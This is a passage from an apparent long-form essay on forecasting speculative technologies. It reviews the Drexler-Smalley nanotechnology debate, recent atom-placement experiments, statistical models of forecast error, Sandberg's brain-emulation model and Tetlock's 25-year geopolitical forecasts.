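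Smalley first argued that a robot inserting one atom would also have to control all the atoms near it, with an arm for each, because they affect how it bonds. The arms would themselves be made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit in the reaction region, which is about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would cling to the arm that carried it, so the arm often couldn't release it in the right spot.

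Both phrases were older than the article. A scientist had already named the two problems in a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, and expected the field to look very far from success "until some morning you wake up and there it is in the newspaper".

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His tools would hold molecules, and most atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours during a reaction without being gripped. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry this way. Smalley countered that a larger building block has more atoms to control and so would need even more fingers, but he accepted that something like an enzyme could do the job. Drexler had the better of this part of the argument, because ribosomes couldn't work if fat fingers ruled out all precise molecular construction.

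Smalley then argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water. Biology has never produced silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. Smalley asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they didn't use water, and said that chemists had failed to find one in centuries of work.

Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or living cells. Chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from vapours, without water, and he proposed adding positional control to these reactions. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could do some of what a surrounding liquid does. This answers the claim that useful chemistry needs water, but doesn't show that dry chemistry can match the range and precision of enzymes, which was the harder part of Smalley's question.

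Smalley made his best argument in the last letter. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to move together along a particular path and a robot arm controls only a few of their possible movements. Drexler had said that an engineer could change the conditions or choose a different product whenever a reaction went wrong. Smalley thought the list of reactions that would work reliably might be "a very, very short list". Neither man could settle the question by argument, because the answer depends on how many reactions experimenters can get to work.

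Smalley and Drexler also disagreed about how to handle errors. Smalley asked how a nanoscale robot would notice that one of its tools had broken. Drexler treated this as ordinary factory engineering, to be handled with computers and spare components. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*, but these solutions existed only as designs.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a narrower objection from Vogel, also made in 2001. He accepted that artificial nanosystems would do many things, but doubted that a single robot would ever move about, recognise a complex chemical environment and copy itself. This objection applies less to the nanofactory, which would stay in one place and receive prepared materials.

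Drexler and Smalley ended their debate without agreeing even on what each had conceded. In *Toward closure* (July 2003), Drexler claimed that Smalley had apparently retracted his view that atom-by-atom construction was impossible. That December, Smalley again wrote that an assembler could not be built on Drexler's principles. In his first open letter, Drexler had quoted Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. If both parts of that remark are right, assemblers will probably be built, but later than their supporters expect.

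### What the 2006 review concluded

Drexler had called for an independent scientific review. The closest thing to one is *Molecular Self-Assembly*, a chapter of *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's review of the US government's nanotechnology programme. In a 2003 law, Congress had asked for a study of whether manufacturers could use molecular self-assembly, in which molecules join up by themselves as they move around and collide in a liquid. The Council's committee found it feasible for materials and simple devices, and chose to examine Drexler's more ambitious idea as well.

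It didn't call that idea impossible, and it noted that Drexler's arguments use accepted scientific knowledge. But it found the arguments hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts in a laboratory. Researchers could model the necessary tools on a computer but couldn't build them, and showing that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it.

The range of reactions such systems could eventually perform can be calculated in theory, as can their error rates, speed and energy efficiency, but the committee concluded that these "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It used the same phrase about which line of research would work best.

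Strictly, this conclusion is about performance. The committee was not asked for an arrival date and didn't say that one was unknowable, but its conclusion makes a date hard to defend. A forecaster can't tell whether anyone would pay to build the machine without knowing how fast or accurate it could be, or count the remaining steps without knowing the best line of research.

The committee compared Drexler's work with two other pieces of visionary engineering. Both comparisons are fair, but they suggest very different waits. One was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, which came 54 years before the first satellite. The other was the study of space elevators hanging from carbon nanotube cables, and nobody has built such an elevator.

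### Placing atoms in 2026

The words "at this time" referred to 2006. Since then, the lack of experiments has become less complete.

Scientists have moved single atoms for decades. In 1989, IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but such atoms are weakly attached to the surface and stay in place only at very low temperatures. Building a solid object requires strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. In 2003, Oyabu and colleagues used a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back.

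CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has added carbon to silicon by mechanical force. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The team instead moves a small, flat silicon chip over a surface holding tall molecules, so that each molecule serves as both the microscope's tip and a tool. Each molecule stands on three legs and carries two carbon atoms on top, under a protective cap of iodine.

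To place a pair of carbon atoms, the team removes hydrogen from two spots on the chip, leaving reactive silicon. It knocks the iodine off a molecule with a voltage, lines the molecule up with the bare spots, and turns the voltage off. It then brings the chip and the molecule together, going 50 picometres (less than half the length of the carbon pair) deeper on each attempt and taking a new image after each one. Eventually the carbon bonds to the silicon. When the team pulls the chip away, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the pair stays on the chip. The molecule is now used up, so the team moves to a fresh one.

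The largest pattern is an X of nine separate pairs of carbon atoms, 18 atoms in all, on the silicon surface. The longest connected piece is a chain of four carbon atoms, which the team made by placing one pair on another. The team made 351 attempts across four kinds of step, and the success rate for each kind was between 84% and 97%. Building two four-atom chains side by side takes one step of each kind, so the sequence should succeed about 70% of the time.

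A companion paper shows how much these rates depend on details. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon that they hadn't prepared with hydrogen. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row. They then designed another tool with shorter legs and with carbon in place of a single germanium atom. This one removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, including 100 at 77 kelvin, and they used it to carve out an L shape about ten atoms in size. (With no failures in 163 attempts, the true failure rate could still be around 2%.)

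Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem is real, since the first tool often came away with an atom it was supposed to leave alone. But the stickiness depends on which bond is weaker, and chemists can change that by redesigning the tool. His claim that pushing molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction is false for these reactions. His claim that the list of workable reactions would be "very, very short" has held up better, because the two papers mainly report adding carbon pairs and removing silicon or hydrogen atoms.

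The results call for caution because both papers are preprints from one company that holds patents on the work, and Blue and colleagues state that their data are not public. The authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have argued for nanofactories for decades. The researchers have to identify their structures by comparing blurry images with simulations, although the images match well and the outcomes repeat.

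| | Achieved by 2026 | What a nanofactory would need |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 18 carbon atoms in separate pairs; connected chains of four | About 5 × 10²² atoms for each gram of carbon |
| Errors | 3 to 16 failures per 100 placements on prepared silicon | A few per billion steps, unless the machine can correct or discard mistakes |
| Speed | One placement at a time, with repeated approaches and images | Around a million steps a second in each of trillions of devices |
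| Tools | A fresh molecule for each placement | Tools that the machine can reload or replace by itself |
| Range | A few reactions on silicon, at 4 to 77 kelvin | Enough reactions to make every part of the product, and of the factory if it is to copy itself |

Even if a placement took only a minute, the microscope would be 60 million times slower than one of Drexler's devices. The error rates are closer to useful than the table suggests, because Blue and colleagues could sometimes repair mistakes. When one of their tools left a loose silicon atom on the surface, they removed it.

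### DNA, proteins and molecular machines

Chemists who work in liquids can make far bigger structures, and in bulk. A typical piece of DNA origami, made from one long strand of about 7,000 bases and many short ones, has several hundred thousand atoms, and a test tube can hold billions of copies. Protein design and synthetic molecular machines have also advanced, winning Nobel Prizes in 2024 and 2016 respectively. The National Research Council describes earlier work in which engineers modified a natural rotating motor protein so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it.

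The ribosome is the best model for this approach. A bacterial ribosome consists of about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules, which can assemble themselves in a test tube. It joins up to about twenty amino acids a second in an order set by a replaceable strand of messenger RNA. A similar machine that worked with other materials would be close to an assembler, although a ribosome depends on a cell to supply its materials.

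Errors limit the size of the structures that self-assembly can build. The National Research Council explains that the chance of a flaw increases with the number of parts, because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If each part has a 0.1% chance of joining wrongly, about 37% of structures with a thousand parts will be perfect. With ten thousand parts, only about one in 22,000 will be. Lowering the temperature reduces errors but soon makes assembly too slow. Engineers can increase the share of perfect structures by sorting and purifying the parts at each stage, which brings the process closer to ordinary manufacturing.

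Chemists working in solution can make huge numbers of copies, but mostly of soft materials that fold or stick together. The CBN team uses a microscope to choose exactly where to form a strong bond, but makes one structure at a time. In 2003 Drexler suggested starting with self-assembly and using the first molecular machines to build better ones. Nobody has yet made a DNA or protein machine that can build hard materials with as much control as the CBN team has.

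### Why there is no curve to extend

An assembler, a machine that could build any object, has no agreed design and therefore no parts list. Researchers can measure how many atoms they place, how often they fail or how many reactions they control, but nobody knows what combination of results would be enough to build one. The number of neurons in a brain, by contrast, is known, so researchers can compare the cost of mapping one neuron with a budget for mapping them all.

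A growth curve drawn through past atom-placement experiments is worthless as a forecast. Oyabu's team placed one silicon atom at a time in 2003, and Cowie and colleagues made a pattern of 18 carbon atoms in 2026, which amounts to a doubling every five and a half years. At that pace, somebody would build a gram of carbon in about four centuries. But this calculation joins two experiments that used different methods, and it assumes that people will go on placing atoms with a single instrument. Trillions of devices working in parallel would make up most of the difference in scale at once, and the curve can't be used to predict when anyone will build them.

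Chipmaking has a long record of steady improvement. The National Research Council noted in 2006 that if the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years, factories would be working at the scale of atoms in about 40 years. It added that actual progress would depend on many unpredictable factors, including whether anyone invented devices that needed such small features, since silicon transistors stop working before they get that small. Even if the trend held, it would lead to very fine patterns on flat wafers, and a machine that could make them still couldn't build a solid object from molecular parts, let alone a copy of itself.

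Partial progress is also worth less here than in brain mapping, where a team that has mapped a tenth of a brain has done roughly a tenth of the mapping. A machine that can make nine-tenths of its own parts still can't copy itself without help, and its numbers can grow only as fast as people supply the missing tenth. The last few parts might be the easiest or the hardest to make.

The recent experiments don't yet show a trend. Success in placing carbon rose from 54% on bare silicon to 93% on silicon prepared with hydrogen, while the redesigned tool no longer left any carbon behind and instead removed silicon every time. Each change came from a choice about the surface or the tool. The next choice could make a much larger structure possible or reveal a reaction that nobody can control, and we can't tell from the figures published so far which is more likely.

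## How uncertainty about an arrival date grows with distance

Chemists who place atoms have no trend to extend yet. Researchers who map brains or build computers do have trends, but their forecasts become less exact the further ahead they reach. A forecaster can misjudge the trend, the amount of progress needed, the length of a step that has no trend, or the yearly chance of a discovery. Each error has a short formula. The worked examples use round numbers and are not forecasts.

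### Noisy trends

The costs of many technologies fall by a roughly steady percentage each year, a pattern known as Moore's law after the best-known case, computer chips. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far ahead forecasters can trust such a trend. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

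Here y is the log of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n(t) is the random shock in year t. Shocks have lasting effects because each year's cost starts from the previous year's level instead of returning to a fixed line.

Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The shocks of the coming years add up, which contributes K²τ to the variance of the error, where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The estimate of μ will also be slightly wrong, and the forecaster repeats that mistake for every year of the forecast, which contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

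variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With twenty years of data, for example, the bracket is 15 for a ten-year forecast and 175 for a fifty-year forecast. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 3.4 times as large at fifty years as at ten. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the misjudged trend causes more of the error than the new shocks do, and at fifty years it accounts for 125 of the 175.

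These cost errors can be converted into errors in arrival dates. Solar panels fell in cost by about 10% a year, with a typical yearly shock of 0.15 on the log scale. With twenty years of data, a cost forecast for such a technology would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.8 ten years ahead and 7 fifty years ahead. At 10% a year, the technology would reach a target cost about six years earlier or later than forecast in the first case, and about twenty in the second.

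The error therefore grows in years but shrinks as a share of the horizon, from nearly 60% to 40%. If this formula holds, a fifty-year date is vague but still informative, which counts against the strong thesis that a date more than fifty years away carries no information.

Arrival dates are only slightly more certain for technologies that improve faster. Farmer and Lafond found that these technologies also had larger shocks. Their straight-line fit to this relationship implies that an arrival date fifty years away would have a typical error of about 13 years for a technology improving at the pace of solar panels, and about 11 years for one improving five times as fast.

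### How the formula did on past costs

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper, including transistors and beer. For each one, they pretended to be in some past year, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, up to twenty years ahead.

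The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. One year's shock partly carries over into the next. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. The same correction would raise the typical error in the fifty-year example from about 20 years to 27.

They also made their own forecast for solar panels. Extending the trend from 2013 gives a median cost of about 33 cents per watt in 2023, in 2020 dollars, with about a two-thirds chance of a cost between 16 and 70 cents. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that a typical panel cost 26 cents per watt in 2023.

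The test provides very little evidence about fifty-year forecasts. Farmer and Lafond extended it to 73 years and found no significant change, but only one of their cost records, the one for American milk, runs for more than forty years, so every test forecast of more than 34 years is for milk.

The study also left out 13 technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear power, which became more expensive. This was reasonable for research on improving technologies, but someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know which group it will join. The 66 technologies it included were also all products that people had already made and sold. Nobody has priced an upload or a nanofactory, so a forecaster can apply the formula only to components such as computing or the cost of mapping a neuron.

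Forecasters also cannot correct for a consistent bias, because studies have found errors in both directions. At horizons beyond eleven years, Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slower than predicted. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) found that both experts and statistical models underestimated progress in almost every energy technology studied, though the models' forecasts were closer to actual 2019 costs.

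A second method of extrapolation offers little protection against error. Wright's law links cost to the total amount produced so far instead of to the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the errors of the two methods and reports that, in the great majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Because both methods extend the same history, their agreement is not independent confirmation of a forecast.

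### An unknown finishing line

A perfectly smooth trend still gives no date unless the forecaster knows how far it has to go. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every d years, and an emulation needs C when the available budget buys S today, then

arrival date = today + d × log₁₀(C/S).

Uncertainty about C, the computing power required, makes the arrival date uncertain. If the largest plausible requirement is 10ᵏ times the smallest, and supply grows tenfold every d years, the latest date is k × d years after the earliest. The levels of detail that most experts favoured at the 2007 workshop span seven orders of magnitude in computing power. If supply grew tenfold every five years, for example, the date would be uncertain by 35 years, even if supply followed that trend exactly.

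In their Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom say that exact numbers aren't necessary because a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years. This justifies using a rough estimate if it is wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, but not by much more. Published estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain run from 10¹² to 10²⁸ calculations per second, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. At five years per factor of ten, that range would spread the dates over 80 years. It probably overstates the real disagreement, because AI Impacts didn't find all of the estimates credible and some concern the brain's useful capacity, which may take far less computing than a cell-by-cell emulation.

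Similarly, raising the budget from a million dollars to a billion brings Sandberg and Bostrom's dates forward by 11 years if computing improves at the optimistic rate, and by 19 years at the cautious one.

This uncertainty is present from the beginning, unlike the errors in a noisy trend. More years of data on computer prices won't reduce it, because they contain no information about brains. If progress slowed so that a tenfold gain took ten years instead of five, the seven orders of magnitude would span 70 years instead of 35. Forecasters of matter replication can't give a range for C at all, because nobody has a design for an assembler.

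### Steps that follow one another

When one step can't start until another has finished, the total wait is the sum of the individual waits:

T = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ

If the steps are independent, their variances add. Four steps that each take about ten years, give or take three, would take about 40 years in total, give or take six (the square root of 4 × 3²), because some delays would be offset by steps that finish early. If the delays all have a common cause, such as a long cut in research funding, they won't cancel out, and the error could be as large as 12 years.

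If one of the four steps could easily take 30 years more or less than expected, the error in the total becomes √(3 × 3² + 30²), or about 30.4 years. Learning the exact length of the other three steps would reduce it only to 30. If the main uncertainty is the time needed to infer a neuron's function from its structure, a forecaster could spend years refining estimates of scanning costs and barely improve the predicted date.

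Adding up the typical time for each step also gives a misleading estimate. Suppose each of four steps has a 90% chance of taking five years and a 10% chance of taking a hundred. The most likely total is 20 years, but the average is 58, and there is about a one-in-three chance of waiting 115 years or more. In 85% of those long waits, only one step takes a hundred years.

Mathematicians call this pattern the principle of a single big jump. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) explains that when certain sums are large, the most likely reason is that one term is large. This typically happens with heavy-tailed quantities, whose extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. With light-tailed quantities, the terms tend to contribute equally. Engineering work on a known design may have a light tail, since managers can add staff or settle for something simpler.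 Open scientific problems more plausibly have heavy tails, though nobody has measured the distribution for problems like those in brain emulation.

A long delay can also cause others. *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments* (2021) covers sums in which each shock affects later terms, and finds that a large total comes from the big jump and the increments that follow it. In brain emulation, for example, researchers who don't yet know which molecules matter can't finish designing the scanner that must detect them.

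When only some parts of a cost are falling, the other parts limit how far the total can fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen. They expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become.

Other steps can proceed in parallel, in which case the arrival date depends on the slowest one. If three independent requirements each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three are ready by then is 12.5%.

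### An unknown yearly chance

Some discoveries have no visible stages, and a forecaster can only guess at the hazard rate. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the standard formula for combining yearly chances. If f is the chance in each year, the chance of at least one success within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

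The table applies it to three yearly rates, chosen for illustration.

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Years until success is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 346 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 69 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | 14 |

People often make mistakes when converting a yearly chance into a chance over a longer period. Tetlock and colleagues describe forecasters who add the yearly chances, so that 1% a year becomes certainty after a century, and others who average them, so that the risk for the whole century stays at 1%.

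Even with the right arithmetic, the yearly chance of success is very hard to know. Ten years of failure have a 98% probability if the yearly chance is 0.2% and a 90% probability if it is 1%, so a forecaster can learn little from a decade without success about which rate is correct. Yet the median waits implied by the two rates differ by nearly three centuries.

A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should also average the chances that the possible rates give, rather than put the average rate into the formula. If the three rates in the table are equally likely, the average of their fifty-year chances is 47%. Their average rate, about 2.1% a year, would give 65%. That figure is too high because, once success is nearly certain, a higher rate raises the average rate but barely raises the chance of success.

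Laplace's rule of succession estimates an unknown rate from a run of failures. After n failed years, it puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2), and within the next T years at T/(n + 1 + T). The answer depends heavily on when the counting starts. If serious attempts at brain emulation began with the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, the rule gives a 55% chance within fifty years. If they began with the 2008 roadmap, it gives 72%, because there have been fewer failures. Before anyone has tried, the rule puts the chance of success in the first year at 50%, which is absurd for a hard problem.

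Tom Davidson, writing about human-level AI for Open Philanthropy, found severe problems with using Laplace's rule in this way. He replaced it with a family of rules whose inputs include the chance of success on the first attempt and the date attempts began. According to the research group Epoch AI, his framework still treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. Davidson chooses the inputs using common sense and comparisons with other developments. This avoids the most implausible results, but the final probability then depends heavily on those choices.

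### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

Sandberg's model combines several of these errors. His program generates a possible future as follows:

1. It picks a level of detail, usually close to level 5 (the electrical activity in each part of a neuron), which determines the computing power required.
2. It picks a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold range equally likely.
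3. It draws a random sample from historical data on computing power, fits a curve to it, and finds the year in which the budget buys enough.
4. It picks a year within the next thirty (counting from 2014) when serious work on scanning begins. It then picks how long scanning takes, typically about ten years with a spread of ten, and how long the neuroscience takes, with a spread of thirty.
5. It takes the latest of the dates for computing, scanning and neuroscience as the arrival date.

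Suppose, for illustration, that a run has enough computing power in 2050 and that research begins in 2030. Scanning takes 12 years and the neuroscience, done in parallel, takes 35. The emulation arrives when the neuroscience is finished in 2065, 15 years after there is enough computing power.

Among the runs that succeeded, the median arrival date was 2064. The middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Computing was the last requirement to be ready in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

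Sandberg notes that the public would get much more warning if computing is the last obstacle, because people would see emulations of smaller animals first. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades of no apparent progress.

The choice of curve for computing power greatly affects the forecast. Sandberg's main version uses an S-shaped curve, in which progress eventually levels off. The paper's appendices contain two alternatives.

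| Data and curve for computing | Median date | Middle half of dates | Runs that never get enough computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data, S-shaped curve | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Nordhaus's data, S-shaped curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None, because the curve eventually passes any level |

An exponential curve predicts a later date for emulation, even though it never levels off, because it follows the slower long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

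Sandberg writes that the alternatives "do not change the conclusions drastically". This is fair for his broader conclusions, such as that the chance of emulation could rise from negligible to substantial within a few decades, but not for the date. The median moves by 51 years when the curve changes, and the middle halves of the first and last rows don't overlap. Quoting the range from 2053 to 2080 as the model's uncertainty leaves out the larger uncertainty about which curve to use.

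The S-shaped curves are hard to believe at both the pessimistic and optimistic ends. They imply that computing will eventually stop getting cheaper, and the budget is capped at a billion dollars, so in some futures that sum never buys enough computing. Sandberg acknowledges that this is pessimistic, since a rich enough civilisation might spend more. At the optimistic end, 5% of his futures have at least 3 × 10⁵² operations per second per dollar by 2100. He cites an estimate that a computer using single atoms as bits could reach 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, so a dollar would have to buy about three trillion kilograms of such a computer.

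The neuroscience estimate is not based on data. Sandberg chose the starting window and the spread himself, and he calls this the hardest part to estimate. Faster computers can't bring the date forward once the neuroscience is the last step, so an optimistic hardware forecast only makes the model depend more on this guess.

Sandberg also assumes that scanning and neuroscience start on the same date and advance in parallel. If neuroscientists need whole-brain scans before they can learn to interpret them, some of the time for neuroscience should be added to the time for scanning, which would make the predicted dates later. But he suggests that better scans could also bring the dates forward by speeding up the neuroscience.

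He describes the inputs as "the author's own guesses" and asks readers to treat the predictions with great skepticism. The model is still useful for seeing which guesses matter. Someone who disagrees with the median of 2064 can change an input and see how far the date moves, which isn't possible when an expert just names a year.

### When the process changes

All of these formulas assume that the way progress is produced will not change. The random walk uses a fixed average rate, the finishing-line calculation uses a fixed time for each tenfold improvement, the sum uses a complete list of steps, and the hazard formula uses the same chance of arrival every year.

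Several of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied had changes in trend, and their test results include the resulting forecast errors. They conclude that such breaks aren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But their evidence comes from ordinary products, mostly over twenty years or less. They also note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for fifty years or less.

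If the average rate of progress wandered at random from year to year, errors would grow much faster. The variance would eventually rise with roughly the cube of the horizon, making the typical error at fifty years about 11 times as large as at ten, instead of 3.4 times. The error would also keep growing as a share of the horizon, until the predicted date was almost useless. The strong thesis depends on this kind of growth. Farmer and Lafond saw no sign of errors growing this fast within twenty years, and beyond 34 years they had data only for milk.

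Forecasters can sometimes see in advance that a trend must change. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept spreading at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Other changes become clear only afterwards. Meng and colleagues think the energy forecasts they studied were too pessimistic because policies, social pressures and markets had changed the whole sector. An intelligence explosion would be a much larger break than any in these records.

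Brain mapping may already have had a break of this kind, since the long-run trend and recent projections differ by about sixty years on when mapping a human connectome will cost a billion dollars. If the cost of mapping a neuron behaved like that of a typical technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, the trend's date in the 2090s would have a typical error of about 18 years. The gap is more than three times that error, so ordinary noise is a poor explanation for it. Either the trend has changed or the new projections are wrong, and a forecaster can't determine which from the error formula.

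## How forecasts made ten to twenty-five years ahead have scored

The error formulas describe how far off a forecast should be if progress continues as it has so far. Researchers can test long-range forecasting more directly by checking decades-old predictions against what happened. Those who have done this report success rates from under 10% to over 75%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the kinds of forecast they collected and the rules they used to score them.

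### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts when making grants. Most of the arguments he found were anecdotal, resting on a few old predictions that believers in long-range forecasting cited because they had come true, or that skeptics cited because they had failed badly. Larger collections of forecasts existed, but he gave seven reasons why they were hard to learn from.

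Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use at some time between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. (It reached about 370.)

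Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. In 1980, forecasters expected 400 cities to have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers checking this forecast found figures for other years but not for 2000, so they had to guess.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50% confidence but overconfident if she claimed 90%. There is usually no baseline either, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people from the same year, to show how hard the questions were. A forecaster can get a perfect record by making only easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years.

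Another of Muehlhauser's reasons is that forecasters had little incentive to try hard, because hardly anyone planned to check their work. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous exercises ever checked. He adds that few researchers designed their studies to show why some forecasts did better than others. He was also unsure how far results for one kind of question apply to another. He was thinking of his foundation's forecasts about grants, but the doubt applies even more strongly to mind uploading, which is unlike anything in the old collections of forecasts.

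He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock had come closest to avoiding these problems with his project on expert political judgment, which used precise questions and numerical probabilities. But when Tetlock published its results in 2005, none of its 25-year forecasts had come due.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts about bombs and borders

Most of Tetlock's questions looked one to five years ahead. He had once written that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". He had also collected some 25-year forecasts as a sideline, and the last of those 25-year periods ended in 2022.

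Tetlock and colleagues used these forecasts to compare two schools of thought. *Radical sceptics* believe that forecasting world politics soon becomes futile, because events too small to notice can change the course of history, and that any long-range success is luck. *Moderate meliorists* believe that accuracy falls at different rates for different subjects, so that some remain partly predictable for decades, especially to people who know them well. Someone who thinks a predicted date for uploading is uninformative if it is more than fifty years away applies the radical sceptics' view to technology, but with a longer time limit.

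In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion. They gave separate answers for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list and also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group specialised in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group specialised in border disputes. The others were well-educated generalists.

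Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Two simple rules served as benchmarks for the forecasters. The "no change" rule gives every event a probability of zero. The "base rate" rule gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating the base-rate rule is an achievement.

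| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Specialists | Generalists | Base-rate rule | "No change" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
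| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Proliferation specialists beat both rules easily at 10 and 25 years, and generalists beat the rules by a smaller margin. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists. Both groups still beat the rules, but by less at 25 years than at 10. Their error was more than a third smaller than the base-rate rule's at 10 years and only about an eighth smaller at 25.

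Brier scores get worse at longer horizons partly because more things change in 25 years than in five, which gives forecasters more chances to be wrong. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, therefore also reports how well people separated the changes that happened from those that didn't. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, proliferation specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while generalists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, forecasters' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

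These results count against radical scepticism, but the evidence is thin. The specialists' success rests on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries that became declared nuclear powers in the period. Two of these cases are linked, since Pakistan's tests came straight after India's in 1998. Specialists gave each of the three a 71–75% chance over 25 years, compared with 51–54% from generalists. They also gave Iran a 52% chance, but it did not become a declared nuclear power. Specialists still led when the forecasts were rescored as if it had.

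Tetlock and colleagues admit many other weaknesses. The samples were small, and the test of expertise was crude because forecasters largely classified themselves. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10%, so a 2% chance had to be rounded down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. They attribute the predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

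They complain that both schools can explain away almost any result, and suggest that each bet on the size of an effect before the next study. Sceptics might say that expertise makes no difference beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and meliorists might say 0.2, give or take 0.15. Across all horizons, specialists had an advantage of 0.40 on proliferation and roughly none on borders, so sceptics who had made that bet would have been badly wrong about proliferation but right about borders.

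### Why specialists did better on bombs

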